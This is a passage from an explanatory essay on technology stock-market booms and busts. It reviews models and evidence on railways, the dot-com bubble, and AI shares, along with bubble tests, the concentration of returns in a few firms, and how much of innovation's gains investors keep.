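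In Pástor and Veronesi's model, investors at first see only a 2% chance that the technology will be adopted. Across all 50,000 simulated histories, shareholders earned the returns they had expected, on average. Prices boom and crash on average only in the histories that ended in adoption, so no investor could have predicted the crash.

The model predicts that technology shares will become much more sensitive to the rest of the market as adoption approaches. Economists call this sensitivity beta, and a share with a beta of 2 tends to fall 2% when other shares fall 1%. The Nasdaq's beta rose from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002, and Pástor and Veronesi conclude that the American economy had adopted the internet by then. The beta of American railroad shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856. Railroad shares fell 58% between June 1853 and October 1857, while other shares fell 34%. Pástor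 and Veronesi interpret this as a sign that the economy was adopting railroads.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Pástor and Veronesi date adoption mainly by the peak in beta and the low point in prices, so neither can confirm the date. Productivity is a more independent check. Its growth sped up after 2002, as the model predicts, but output per hour had already accelerated in 1995, five years before the crash. The panic of 1857 had other causes too, including an embezzlement at a large Ohio financial company and the loss of a cargo of gold at sea. Campbell and Turner found little evidence of this mechanism for British railways.

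The model also cannot explain overbuilding, because its investors put a negligible sum into the technology before adopting it. Pástor and Veronesi accept that irrational behaviour may have contributed to the unused fibre of the 1990s.

### Bubbles that everybody expects to burst

A share's price can exceed the value of its dividends even when no buyer is mistaken, if each expects to sell at a higher price. Economists call this a rational bubble. Such a bubble cannot have a known end date, because nobody would buy on the day before, so nobody would buy the day before that, and so on back to the beginning. Most models therefore make the date random. They also usually assume an asset that pays nothing, such as paper money, because dividends that keep pace with the economy rule out a bubble.

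*General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (Hirano, Kishi and Toda, 2026) shows how a new technology could produce a rational bubble in ordinary shares. In their model, young people save part of their earnings by buying shares and sell them when old. New knowledge at first makes knowledge-intensive goods much cheaper to produce but does less for other work, and firms cannot easily replace one with the other. Profits from the cheaper goods then grow more slowly than people's earnings. Savings grow with earnings, so share prices rise faster than dividends.

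Suppose share prices grow by 5% a year and dividends by 3%. A share that costs 25 times its dividend will cost 37 times its dividend after 20 years and 100 times after about 72. If this continued forever, dividends would become too small to justify the price, and buyers would be paying partly for the prospect of resale. But each year the technology may mature and start to help all kinds of work equally. Profits and earnings then grow at the same rate, and the price drops to the value of the dividends. Buyers know this will happen but not when, and the gains in the meantime are enough to compensate them.

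The bubble also pays for research. Founders sell their shares at inflated prices, so more skilled workers become inventors, and their inventions remain useful after the crash. This could help explain the overbuilding that Pástor and Veronesi's model leaves out, although Hirano and his co-authors model research rather than cables or track.

On their account, dividends should fall behind share prices from the beginning of a boom. White's evidence from the 1920s doesn't fit this well, since dividends kept up until about the start of 1928.

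The assumption about risk is a bigger difficulty, because the bubble exists only if risk aversion is below 1. Somebody whose risk aversion is 1 is indifferent between having £100 in total wealth and having an even chance of £50 or £200. Hirano and colleagues' model requires investors who prefer the gamble. Pástor and Veronesi's investors, with a risk aversion of 4, would accept a certain £63 instead. The two models cannot describe the same investors, and most research on share prices assumes risk aversion well above 1.

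### Disagreement and short selling

The learning and rational-bubble models both assume that investors share beliefs. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI shares, describes an older theory that depends on disagreement. Edward Miller explained in 1977 why optimists set the price when short selling is difficult, as it was for Palm. In 1978 Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed that the price can rise above even the optimists' valuation.

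Suppose an industry will choose between two technical standards next year, and everybody thinks each is equally likely to win. If the first wins, one group of investors will value a company's future dividends at £120 a share and another group at £80. If the second wins, the valuations will be reversed. Today both groups think the dividends are worth £100 on average. But whichever standard wins, the owner can sell to the more optimistic group for £120, so a buyer will pay almost £120 now. If short selling were easy, next year's pessimists would sell borrowed shares and push the price back towards £100.

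This theory predicts heavy trading during a boom, as shares pass from one group to the other, and falling prices when more shares come on sale. The learning model does not easily explain heavy trading, because people with the same beliefs have little reason to trade with each other. The fall in internet share prices as lock-ups ended in 2000 fits the prediction about new supply, although option prices suggest that betting against these shares was cheap. Haddad, Ho and Loualiche also attribute the high value of patents during booms to disagreement among investors.

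### Perez's cycle of installation and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez gives a broader historical account in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). In her view, investors who made money in mature industries put it into a new technology in search of better returns. During what she calls the installation period, they speculate and pay for far more infrastructure than customers yet need. Prices rise well beyond what profits justify, then crash. The infrastructure survives, governments and firms adapt to it, and the technology spreads through the economy in what she calls the deployment period.

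Perez identifies five revolutions since 1771. The table pairs the starting year of each, as Harry Mamaysky of Columbia Business School lists it in Advisor Perspectives, with the crash that best fits.

| Revolution | Start | Crash | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | 1771 | British canal shares, 1793 | 22 |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | British railway shares, 1845 | 16 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875 | American shares, 1893 | 18 |
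| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | American shares, 1929 | 21 |
| Information and telecommunications | 1971 | Technology shares, 2000 | 29 |

The pattern looks regular partly because stock markets crash so often that almost any 30-year period contains a fall somebody could call the turning point. Mamaysky found that American shares lost 15% in 1893, less than the 24% they lost in 1917, a fall that doesn't fit the pattern. They fell 38% in 1973 and 1974, at the start of the information age, because of an oil shock.

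Burnett writes in *Understanding Technological Revolutions* that Perez claims the structure of the cycle repeats, but not its length or outcome. That makes her account hard to refute. A fair test would have to specify in advance the technology, its starting date and the latest date for a crash. A technology that spread through the economy without a crash, or delivered most of its gains before one, would then count against her account. Electricity is already a difficult case for the theory, because American factories gained most from it in the 1920s, after the age to which Perez assigns it had ended and before the crash of 1929.

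The theory's predictions for AI depend on whether AI started a new revolution. Mamaysky suggests that a new age began with ChatGPT in 2022. If so, and if the crash takes as long to arrive as in past revolutions, it would come between 2038 and 2051. If AI belongs to the revolution that began in 1971, the crash has already happened, and the technology should now be spreading through the economy.

### How often booms end in busts

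Five revolutions are too few to show how often booms fail, but three studies use larger samples. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Alina Sorescu and co-authors, 2018) covers major innovations. *Bubbles for Fama* (Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, 2019) covers American industries whose shares had at least doubled within two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports a count of booms in which a new technology needed a physical buildout.

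| Study | Sample | Episodes | Result | Failed technologies included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorescu and co-authors | Major innovations, 1825–2000 | 51 | 37 bubbles (73%) | Hardly any |
| Greenwood, Shleifer and You | Industries with soaring shares, 1926–2014 | 40 | 21 falls of 40% or more within two years (53%) | Yes, if their industry's shares soared |
| Warren and Gildea | Buildouts among nearly 800 technologies, over three centuries | About 200 | About 75% ended in a bust | Only those that attracted a buildout |

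Sorescu's figure shows how often an important innovation came with a bubble. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites the count as evidence that technology bubbles are more common than not. But investors at the time couldn't know which inventions would succeed. Including failed technologies could raise or lower the figure, because some were hyped enough to cause bubbles and others went unnoticed.

Greenwood and his co-authors chose their episodes by price alone, which investors could see at the time. The chance of a crash was about 20% after a rise of 50%, 53% after 100% and 80% after 150%. Yet average returns after these rises were not unusually low, because the industries that did not crash often kept rising. Even those that did crash rose by about another 30% first. This fits Pástor and Veronesi's claim that investors cannot predict the fall. But industries with volatile prices and many new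 share issues were more likely to crash and earned less afterwards, which suggests that some of the boom prices were mistakes. Several of the 40 episodes come from the late 1990s, so they overlap.

William Gildea's count of buildouts includes British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. A quarter of the booms had no bust, so about three in eight of all booms led to a fall of at least 58%.

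Warren and Gildea think that AI resembles the past busts in two ways. Investors can buy shares in companies that do only AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for the construction. Builders in past busts got ahead of their paying customers, but AI companies had not done so by late 2026. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. To cover the centres that companies have committed to build over the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year. By these figures, the yearly cost would almost quadruple.

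### Testing for a bubble while it is happening

Statisticians try to recognise bubbles from prices alone, without waiting for a crash. The most widely used test, by Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, relies on the idea that an ordinary share price follows something close to a random walk. How far it has already risen says little about what it will do next month. In a bubble, the price rises faster the higher it gets. The test estimates

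change in price = a + b × previous price + random noise

over many stretches of the data. A value of b near zero is normal, and a value clearly above zero means that prices are "explosive". If b is 0.02 a month and prices are in logarithms, a share that has doubled rises about 1.4 percentage points a month faster than it did at the start. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas routinely applies the test to house prices.

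Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* that the bubble test gives false alarms during technological change. When a general-purpose technology spreads, investors expect dividend growth to speed up temporarily, so the correct price can accelerate without a bubble. They simulated share prices with such a technology and no speculation. The test should have falsely reported a bubble in 5% of the simulations, but it did so in 93% when applied to prices and 100% when applied to price-dividend ratios.

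To correct for this, they estimate how share prices moved with productivity, spending on information technology and patents before the boom, subtract the part of the price that these measures explain, and apply the test to the rest. For the Nasdaq, the ordinary test detected a brief bubble in May 1996 and another from November 1999 to March 2000. After the adjustment, only December 1999 to March 2000 remained. For the AI boom of 2020–2025, they found no sign of a bubble in the index, although Tesla and Apple still showed some signs of one.

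Adjusting for technology can hide a bubble, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose speculation adds £40 to a share's price, and the excitement also leads firms to buy more computers and file more patents. If the method attributes £25 of the rise to technology, only £15 is left for the test to detect. A positive result is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one. Chen and colleagues also found that the relationship between prices and the technology measures was unstable in both periods, so it is risky to assume that the earlier relationship continued into the boom.

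Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, reach a different conclusion about AI. They adjusted the test for volatility, because a price that suddenly starts to swing more widely can look explosive. They found widespread signs of a bubble, at different times, in the daily share prices of twelve technology and chip companies. Tesla showed them from June 2020 to March 2021 and Nvidia from January to August 2024. In the current cycle, the signs were strongest for Alphabet and the chipmaker TSMC.

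The two papers disagree partly because Sarkar and Wells test whether prices accelerated, while Chen and colleagues test whether they accelerated by more than the technology measures can explain. Sarkar and Wells date the 1990s Nasdaq bubble from April 1995 to September 2000, more than five years, and Chen and colleagues find a bubble of four months. But the adjustment for technology can't be the only reason for the gap, since Chen and colleagues' ordinary test also found a much shorter bubble than Sarkar and Wells did. The results depend heavily on how researchers set up the test.

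The choice of companies also affects the results. Sarkar and Wells studied companies that were among the most valuable in March 2026, and companies usually reach that position because their shares have soared. An index also includes firms whose shares did not. An explosive price is also not necessarily too high. Nvidia's shares traded at about $147 in November 2024, three months after its supposed bubble had ended and roughly eight times their price in January 2023. An investor who sold because of the test would have missed part of that gain.

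Wang and Chen see real revenue behind the largest listed chip and cloud companies, but signs of a bubble in private AI developers, application firms with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. Price-based tests for bubbles need a long series of market prices, which private companies don't have.

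## Whether prices picked out the eventual winners

Investors can value an industry correctly even if the price of every firm in it turns out to be wrong. Suppose two firms are competing to set the standard for a new technology, and the winner's future profits are worth £100 million today. If nobody can tell which firm will win, each should be priced at £50 million, which values the industry correctly at £100 million. When one wins, it turns out to have been worth twice its price, and the other nothing. Investors made a mistake only if they could have judged in advance which firm was more likely to win.

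### How few shares account for the gains

Choosing the right firms matters because very few of them produce most of the stock market's gains. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?*, Bessembinder (2018) compared every common share listed on the main American exchanges since 1926 with one-month Treasury bills, which are very safe short-term loans to the US government. He counts a firm as creating wealth if its shareholders end up with more money than Treasury bills would have given them.

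*One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) extends the count to the end of 2025. After subtracting losses, 29,081 firms created $91 trillion, half of it from 46 firms. The best 1,082 firms, or 3.7%, account for the whole amount. About 17,200 of the others left their shareholders $10.7 trillion worse off than Treasury bills would have, and the remaining 10,800 or so made gains that cancelled those losses. With dividends reinvested, the median share lost 6.9% over its whole time on the market, while the mean gain was more than 30,000%. The pattern is similar worldwide. Bessembinder's study of some 64,000 shares found that 2.4% of firms created all the net wealth between 1991 and 2020, according to *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, a page from the W. P. Carey School of Business at his university.

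The gains have become more concentrated. Between 1926 and 2016, 89 firms accounted for half of the net wealth, but between 2017 and 2025 only 13 did, and Nvidia alone accounted for 9.3%. The later figures use share prices at the end of 2025, so they partly reflect what investors expected from AI. The same count in March 2000 would have put Cisco near the top, just before its share price fell sharply.

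The highest percentage returns often came from firms that had nothing to do with new technology. A dollar invested in the tobacco company Altria in 1926 grew to $4.4 million, a return of 16.5% a year for a century. The second-highest return came from Vulcan Materials, which sells sand and gravel, according to the financial journalist Robin Powell.

Chance alone can produce such a lopsided result. Bessembinder gives the example of a share that rises or falls by 20% each period with equal chances. After two periods, it has a 25% chance of having gained 44%, a 50% chance of having lost 4% and a 25% chance of having lost 36%. The average return is zero, but the chance of a loss is 75%. He also simulated shares whose monthly returns averaged 0.5% with a standard deviation of 20%, slightly more than the 18% of real shares. After ten years, the average return was 82% and the median was −85%. Nobody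 could have picked the winners in advance, because all the simulated shares had identical prospects.

### Why a winner looks cheap afterwards

In a hypothetical case, an investor buys 100 new firms for £10 million each. Over the next 25 years, one grows to be worth £10 billion and the other 99 fail. The investor has turned £1 billion into £10 billion, a return of 9.6% a year. If investors want 9.6% a year for this kind of risk, £10 million was a fair price for every firm.

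In hindsight, the winner's starting price does not look fair. Its eventual £10 billion, discounted at 9.6% a year, was worth £1 billion at the start, so its shares sold for a hundredth of their value. This is an extreme case of the selection bias that Pástor and Veronesi warned about.

If a careful analyst could have known that the winner was one of ten particular firms, each of those ten would have been worth £100 million and the other 90 nothing. If all 100 still sold for £10 million each, the analyst could have earned 20% a year by buying the ten. Investors would then have made a mistake, and the evidence would be an unusually high average return on a group of firms chosen in advance, since one firm's thousandfold gain does not reveal such a mistake.

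Investors who can't identify the winners in advance will usually miss them if they hold shares in only a few companies. Bessembinder simulated holding one randomly chosen stock each month from 1926 to 2016, and this strategy did worse than the market in 96% of the simulations.

### The winners and the favourites of 2000

The table lists the five firms that have created the most wealth since 1926, using Bessembinder's totals as Powell reports them, and each firm's approximate market value when the Nasdaq peaked.

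| Firm | First public sale of shares | Market value, March 2000 | Net wealth created by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1980 | $20 billion | $5.0 trillion |
| Nvidia | 1999 | $4 billion | $4.6 trillion |
| Microsoft | 1986 | $525 billion | $4.0 trillion |
| Alphabet (Google) | 2004 | Not listed | $3.6 trillion |
| Amazon | 1997 | $23 billion | $2.3 trillion |

At the height of the dot-com boom, Apple, Nvidia and Amazon were together worth roughly a tenth as much as Cisco. Investors already knew that Microsoft was a winner, but they paid so much for its shares that the price did not regain its 1999 peak until 2016.

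Amazon first sold shares in May 1997 at $1.50, adjusted for the share splits of the next two years. On the same basis, the shares fell 94%, from a close of $106.69 in December 1999 to $5.97 in September 2001, and did not pass the old peak until October 2009. At the end of 2025 they were worth about $4,600, which is about 3,000 times the listing price, 770 times the low and 43 times the peak. A buyer at the peak earned 15.6% a year, compared with about 8% for the S&P 500 including dividends, so in hindsight even the peak price was too low.

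Whether the price was sensible depends on how likely Amazon was to succeed. Suppose investors wanted 15% a year and believed that Amazon would either do as well as it eventually did or become worthless. The peak price was then fair only if success was 88% likely, which is far too high for a shop that had never made a profit. The price at the low was fair if success was about 4% likely. Amazon had about $2 billion of debt and analysts had warned that it might run out of cash, but it was selling about $3 billion of goods a year, so 4% seems too low. Buyers at the peak probably overpaid, although they did very well.

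Amazon's shares kept beating the market even after its success was obvious. They had gained 49,000% by May 2017, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Amazon's 49,000 percent gain* (2017), and rose almost fivefold from then to the end of 2025.

Google was founded in 1998 and stayed private through the boom and the crash, so investors who wanted to own a guide to the web in January 2000 bought Yahoo. Yahoo peaked at about $125 billion, more than three times Amazon's highest value during the boom. Verizon bought its internet business in 2017 for about $4.5 billion. Yahoo's shareholders did better than that price suggests, mainly because the company had bought a large stake in the Chinese retailer Alibaba in 2005, an investment nobody could have foreseen in 2000.

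When Google went public in August 2004, investors were wary. The company had hoped for $108 to $135 a share but settled for $85, which valued it at $23 billion, more than 200 times its 2003 profit. By the end of 2025, an investor who had bought at $85 and kept all the shares, including those from later splits, had about 147 times the original investment, a return of 26% a year before dividends.

Network-equipment makers seemed the safer choice in 2000, but several later lost most or all of their value. Cisco was briefly the most valuable company in the world that March, at about $550 billion, or 200 times its yearly profit. Nortel then made up more than a third of the main Canadian share index, but it went bankrupt in 2009 and its shareholders got nothing. Lucent, worth about $250 billion in late 1999, merged with the French firm Alcatel in 2006 in a deal that valued it at about $13 billion.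 Juniper Networks, a younger rival of Cisco, was worth more than $70 billion in October 2000, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought it in 2025 for $14 billion.

Investors were right that Cisco would lead its industry, but its profits later grew far less than was needed to justify its 2000 share price. Recognising a strong firm is not enough to earn a good return if other investors have recognised it too and the price already reflects its strength.

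Several later winners were not yet on the stock market in March 2000. Besides Google, these include Netflix, which listed in 2002, Tesla, which was founded in 2003 and listed in 2010, and Facebook, which was founded in 2004 and listed in 2012. Investors could buy Apple and Nvidia, but Apple made most of its later fortune from the iPhone, which it launched in 2007, and in 2000 Nvidia's chips were mainly for computer games. Each company's share price in 2000 could have reflected its later products only as a remote possibility.

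### Whether investors undervalue innovation

Researchers can avoid hindsight by choosing firms with a rule that uses only information available at the time, and then following all of them, including those that fail.

A related approach measures how investors react to new inventions. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) estimates the value of 1.8 million patents that listed firms received between 1926 and 2010. The US patent office announces new patents every Tuesday, so the paper measures how much each firm's shares rose or fell relative to the market between that Tuesday and Thursday. It multiplies the part of the movement it attributes to the patent by the firm's market value, then scales the result up by 2.27 because investors already expected the office to approve about 56% of applications. The median patent was worth $3.2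 million in 1982 prices, and the top 1% were worth more than $121 million each.

Amazon received a patent in November 2001, six weeks after its shares hit their low, for using customers' shopping carts to recommend other products. The shares rose 34% in two days. IBM's patent on a system for reserving an aeroplane toilet had no such effect on IBM's shares, although it received more citations from later inventors than about 80% of patents from the same year. IBM eventually stopped paying to renew it.

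Kogan and his co-authors found that patents investors valued more highly went on to receive more citations. Firms whose patents were worth one standard deviation more grew by an extra 2.5% to 4.6% over the next five years. Investors could therefore tell good inventions from poor ones, as Nicholas found for the 1920s, but neither result shows whether the overall level of prices was right. The individual estimates are rough. Patents account for only about 1.5% of the variation in share returns over those three days, and the method multiplies the return attributed to a patent by its owner's market value, so the estimate depends heavily on the size of the firm.

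Cohen, Diether and Malloy (2012), in *Misvaluing Innovation*, tested directly whether prices were too low by asking whether investors notice which firms are good at research. For each firm, they used eight years of data to estimate how strongly sales growth had followed research spending. They then compared firms with good and poor records that were spending equally heavily on research.

Between 1980 and 2009, the firms with good records earned 0.93 percentage points a month more than the others, or over 11% a year, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. They also produced more patents and new products. Most of the gap in returns opened in the first year and did not reverse, which suggests that investors had undervalued these firms by roughly 11% relative to the others. That is a serious error, but far smaller than the hundredfold mispricing that hindsight seems to reveal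 in a winner.

The result also rests on few firms, since the group with good records and high spending contained only ten shares on average. When Cohen and his co-authors split firms at the median level of research spending instead, the group grew to 29 shares and the gap shrank to 0.55 points a month. The gap was 0.46 points a month in the 1980s, too small to distinguish from chance, and larger in the next two decades. Abroad, it was about one point a month in Britain and about a third of a point in Japan and Germany.

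*Innovative efficiency and stock returns* (Hirshleifer, Hsu and Li, 2013) measured research skill by the number of patents or citations a firm obtained for each dollar it spent on research. Shares in efficient firms earned higher returns, which Hirshleifer, Hsu and Li attribute partly to investors paying too little attention. According to the investment research firm CXO Advisory, an early draft covering 1981 to 2006 put the gap at 0.28 to 0.42 percentage points a month, or 3% to 5% a year. Cohen and his co-authors reproduced the effect and found that it came mainly from poor returns on inefficient firms. This suggests that investors overvalued bad research more than they undervalued good research.

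Both samples end before the studies appeared in journals in 2013, so they can't show whether the gaps survived publication. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff found that 97 published patterns in share returns were on average 58% smaller after publication. A fall of that size would reduce the 11% gap to less than 5% a year, and the gap between efficient and inefficient firms to about 2% or less.

In *Pricing Technological Innovators*, Bena, Fisher and colleagues (2023) tested a related measure on later data, dividing the number of patents a firm received in a year by its market value. Between 1926 and 2021, shares in firms with high scores returned about 7% a year more than shares in firms with low scores, and part of the gap lasted for ten years. Fewer than ten years of the sample came after 2013, so the average is weak evidence about returns after the earlier research was published. Dividing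 by market value also gives high scores to firms whose shares are cheap for reasons unrelated to their inventions.

Goyal and Wahal (2023), in *R&D, Expected Profitability, and Expected Returns*, dispute that investors undervalue research. Between 1975 and 2021, firms that spent heavily on research earned about 1.9% a year more than a standard model of share returns predicts. The extra return disappeared when Goyal and Wahal measured profitability by cash instead of accounting profit. Research-heavy firms generate more cash than their accounting profits reflect, and firms with high cash profits tend to earn high returns whether or not they do much research. Goyal and Wahal think the studies by Cohen's and Hirshleifer's teams went wrong by leaving out expected profitability. But their own result comes from grouping firms by how much they spent on research, while the other two teams grouped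 firms by how well they used that spending.

The extra return Bena and colleagues found also disappears once they allow for expected growth. Neither result proves that prices were right, because economists disagree about why firms with high cash profits or high expected growth earn higher returns. If investors undervalue such firms, they undervalue many innovative firms too. Goyal and Wahal accept that their test cannot rule this out.

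## Who received the gains

Many investors who bought railways, electrical companies or telecom networks as a group, and so didn't need to pick the winners, still earned little, even when the technology later did everything its supporters had hoped. Customers received most of the gains, and newer investors and firms received much of the rest.

### How much innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value that innovation created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. He counted only the profit a firm earns by being ahead of its rivals, excluding the normal return on its buildings and machines. This profit added about 0.19 percentage points a year to the return on companies' capital.

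The 2.2% depends on two other figures. Nordhaus estimated from data on profits and productivity that firms at first keep about 7% of the savings from an innovation and pass the rest to customers through lower prices. He judged that rivals and newer inventions erode this share by about a fifth each year.

A simplified version of the calculation uses the present-value formula. At a discount rate of 9%, an invention that saves £100 a year for ever is worth £100 ÷ 0.09, or £1,111, to society. The inventor's income starts at £7 a year and shrinks by 20% a year, so it is worth £7 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20), or £24, which is 2.2% of the invention's value to society. At a discount rate of 5%, the inventor's share is 1.4%. If the discount rate is 9% but the inventor's income shrinks by only 5% a year, the share is 4.5%.

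Nordhaus's estimate leaves out gains that one firm makes at another's expense. If a new firm earns £50 million and its older rivals lose £45 million, the economy-wide figures show a gain of only £5 million, so the new firm's owners can do far better than the average suggests. He also attributed all productivity growth to firms' own innovation, although public research and ideas from abroad produced some of it. If firms' own inventions produced only half, they kept about 4.4% of the value they created. But official output figures miss much of the benefit of new products, so the true share could be lower.

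The estimate also excludes the normal return that investors receive on their capital. Most Victorian railways earned less than a normal return after the mid-1870s, so by Nordhaus's definition their owners kept none of the gains.

### Sharing profits with new capital

Total company profits have kept up with the economy. Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, found that American profits stayed between 8% and 10% of GDP from 1929 to 2000, except during the Depression. But a growing economy needs more factories and equipment, and the people who pay for them want a share of the profits.

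The table shows an imaginary industry whose customers want four times as much of its product as before. In the second column, companies sell 30 million new shares at £10 each and expand just enough to meet demand. In the third, they sell 40 million and build too much.

| | Before | After expansion | After overbuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money invested | £100 million | £400 million | £500 million |
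| Number of shares | 10 million | 40 million | 50 million |
| Yearly profit | £10 million | £40 million | £40 million |
| Profit per share | £1 | £1 | 80p |

The industry's profits quadruple in both cases. After the expansion, somebody who bought a share for £10 still earns £1 a year. The new shareholders paid for the extra capacity, so they have taken nothing from the old ones. After the overbuilding, the old shareholders earn a fifth less.

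Bernstein and Arnott measured dilution by comparing the total value of American shares with an index of share prices. If a market's total value rises tenfold while prices rise fivefold, the number of shares has doubled. Between the end of 1925 and the end of 2001, the ratio of total value to prices rose 5.49-fold, which implies that the number of shares grew by about 2.3% a year.

That figure overstates how much existing owners gave up. When a family first sells shares in its old business to the public, the total value of the market rises without diluting the shares investors already own. Still, Bernstein and Arnott reached a similar result when they found that earnings and dividends per share had grown about two percentage points a year more slowly than GDP since 1871.

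Bernstein and Arnott found larger gaps abroad. In 16 countries between 1900 and 2000, real dividends per share fell by an average of 0.5% a year while GDP grew by 2.8%. The gap was 4.1 points in the nine countries badly damaged by war and 2.3 points in the other seven. They argue that the war-damaged countries had to issue many new shares to rebuild. Inflation, price controls and confiscation probably hurt shareholders too, so new shares may explain only part of the difference.

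Companies may also have reinvested their profits badly. Ritter (2005), in *Economic growth and equity returns*, calculates that American companies earned profits of almost 7% of their share prices on average during the twentieth century and paid dividends of about 4.5%. Reinvesting the remaining 2.5% should have raised real dividends by about 2.5% a year, but they grew by only 0.6%. Part of the shortfall arises because share indices replace old companies with new ones that pay lower dividends, but Ritter does not know how large that part is.

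### New firms in place of old ones

Bernstein and Arnott suggest that rapid technological change can hurt shareholders the way war does, by making equipment worthless. This happened to British canal owners. Canal shares rose by 140% between 1816 and 1824, according to a 2015 Credit Suisse yearbook by the economists Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton. After the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825, canal share prices fell by more than 70% over the next quarter-century.

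Jeremy Greenwood and Boyan Jovanovic argued in 1999 that news of a major technology should lower the whole stock market at first, because existing firms will lose business to firms that are not yet listed or founded. Suppose listed firms earn £5 a year, which is worth £100 at a discount rate of 5%. Investors then learn that total profits will double in ten years and that new firms will earn three-quarters of them from then on. All future profits, including those of the new firms, are now worth £161. But the listed firms will earn only £2.50 a year after the first decade, so their shares fall to £69 even though investors have foreseen the technology perfectly.

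Bart Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001) applied this idea to computers. American shares were worth more than a year's GDP in 1972 and only 45% of it in 1974. The ratio stayed low for about a decade, then climbed above 200% by 2000, and much of the rise came from companies that listed after the fall. The oil shock of late 1973 is an obvious alternative explanation for the fall. Hobijn and Jovanovic reply that prices fell most in industries that later invested heavily in information technology, which the price of oil does not easily explain.

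Their account holds only if investors understood by early 1973 what computers would do to established firms. Intel had begun selling its first microprocessor only in late 1971, and American productivity growth did not speed up until 1995. Given how badly investors judged the timing of railways, electricity and the internet, they seem unlikely to have foreseen the effects of computers so well.

*Displacement Risk and Asset Returns* (Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas, 2012) examines how the arrival of new firms affects returns. Today's investors cannot buy shares in companies that have not yet been founded. Much of the value of those companies will go to their founders, so the consumption of today's investors will grow more slowly than the economy's. Interest rates should therefore be lower than the Ramsey rule predicts from national growth, for much the same reason that the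 gains of mill owners may not have affected consol yields.

Investors who fear displacement should also be willing to pay extra for companies that would benefit from it. For example, a share might have an equal chance of being worth £150 if a new technology ruins older firms and £50 if it doesn't, for an average of £100. If investors expect to be so much poorer in the first case that an extra pound would be worth twice as much to them, they will pay about £117, ignoring any discount for waiting. They lose 14% on average, but the share insures them against the ruin of older firms. The cost of this insurance could explain some of the low returns on new-technology shares, although nobody has established how much.

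### Paying too much at the start

Jeremy Siegel gives the best-known evidence that investors overpay for growth. In *The Future for Investors* (2005), he compared IBM with Standard Oil of New Jersey, the company that became Exxon, from 1950 to 2003. IBM's profits per share grew by about 11% a year and Standard Oil's by about 7.5%, but investors paid on average 27 times yearly profits for IBM and 13 times for Standard Oil. Because of Standard Oil's lower price, reinvested dividends bought many more of its shares, and its investors earned 14.4% a year against 13.8% for IBM's.

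Siegel also followed the original members of the S&P 500 from 1957. The index had added 917 companies by 2003, many from new industries, but an investor who kept only the original firms and their successors would have beaten the index by roughly half a percentage point a year. Part of the gap reflects bad timing, because companies often join the index after their shares have soared.

Newly listed companies show a larger effect. Credit Suisse cites a study by Ritter of 7,793 American companies that went public between 1980 and 2012. Their shares rose 17.9% on average on the first day, then did 18.6% worse than the market over three years, or roughly six percentage points a year. In Britain, £1 invested in companies listed for three years or less grew to £20 between 1980 and 2014, while £1 invested in companies listed for more than twenty years grew to £61. These figures measure the cost of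 buying young companies in every kind of business.

London Business School's *Established industries often beat new technology* (2015) reports that since 1900, the past year's best-performing industries have gone on to beat the worst by 6.1 percentage points a year in the United States and 5.3 in Britain, before trading costs. If investors simply overpaid for fashionable industries, the past year's best performers should have done worse. Industries that looked expensive relative to their assets or dividends did tend to earn less than cheap ones. Both patterns can hold if an overpriced industry often keeps rising for another year or more.

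Patient investors also did better from the dot-com boom than the crash suggests. According to Credit Suisse, American technology shares returned 10.5% a year from 1995 to 2014, compared with 9.9% for the whole market. At the end of 2014, only people who had bought between January and September 2000 still had a loss.

### Growth and share returns across countries

If growth enriched shareholders, fast-growing countries should have had the best share returns. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton tested this in *Triumph of the Optimists* (2002), and Ritter repeated the comparison with different growth figures. *What Matters More for Emerging Markets Investors* (Hsu, Ritter and colleagues, 2022) added more countries and years. All three measure the correlation between real share returns and growth in real output per head, where 1 means the two moved together perfectly and 0 means no relationship.

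| Source | Countries | Period | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Triumph of the Optimists* | 16 | 1900–2000 | −0.27 |
| *Triumph of the Optimists* | 16 | 1951–2000 | −0.03 |
| Ritter | 16 | 1900–2002 | −0.37 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 21 developed | 1900–2019 | −0.31 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 15 emerging | 1988–2019 | 0.19 |

In Ritter's data on 16 countries, Japan's output per head grew fastest, at 2.9% a year, and its shares returned 4.1% a year after inflation. South Africa's output per head grew slowest, at 0.9% a year, but its shares returned 6.7%.

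None of the correlations in the table that were tested for significance is statistically different from zero. If the 21 developed countries were independent cases, their true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.14. The real range is wider because neighbouring economies grow together. There is good evidence that growth did not bring much higher returns, but only weak evidence that it brought lower ones.

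The result for emerging markets depends on which Chinese shares are used. Hsu and his co-authors used the shares that Chinese citizens could buy, which returned 4.4% a year after inflation from 1993. With the shares that foreigners could buy, the correlation between growth and returns would have been negative. They also note that returns are more closely related to growth in total output than to growth in output per head, partly because of South Africa, whose population rose from about 5 million to 58 million.

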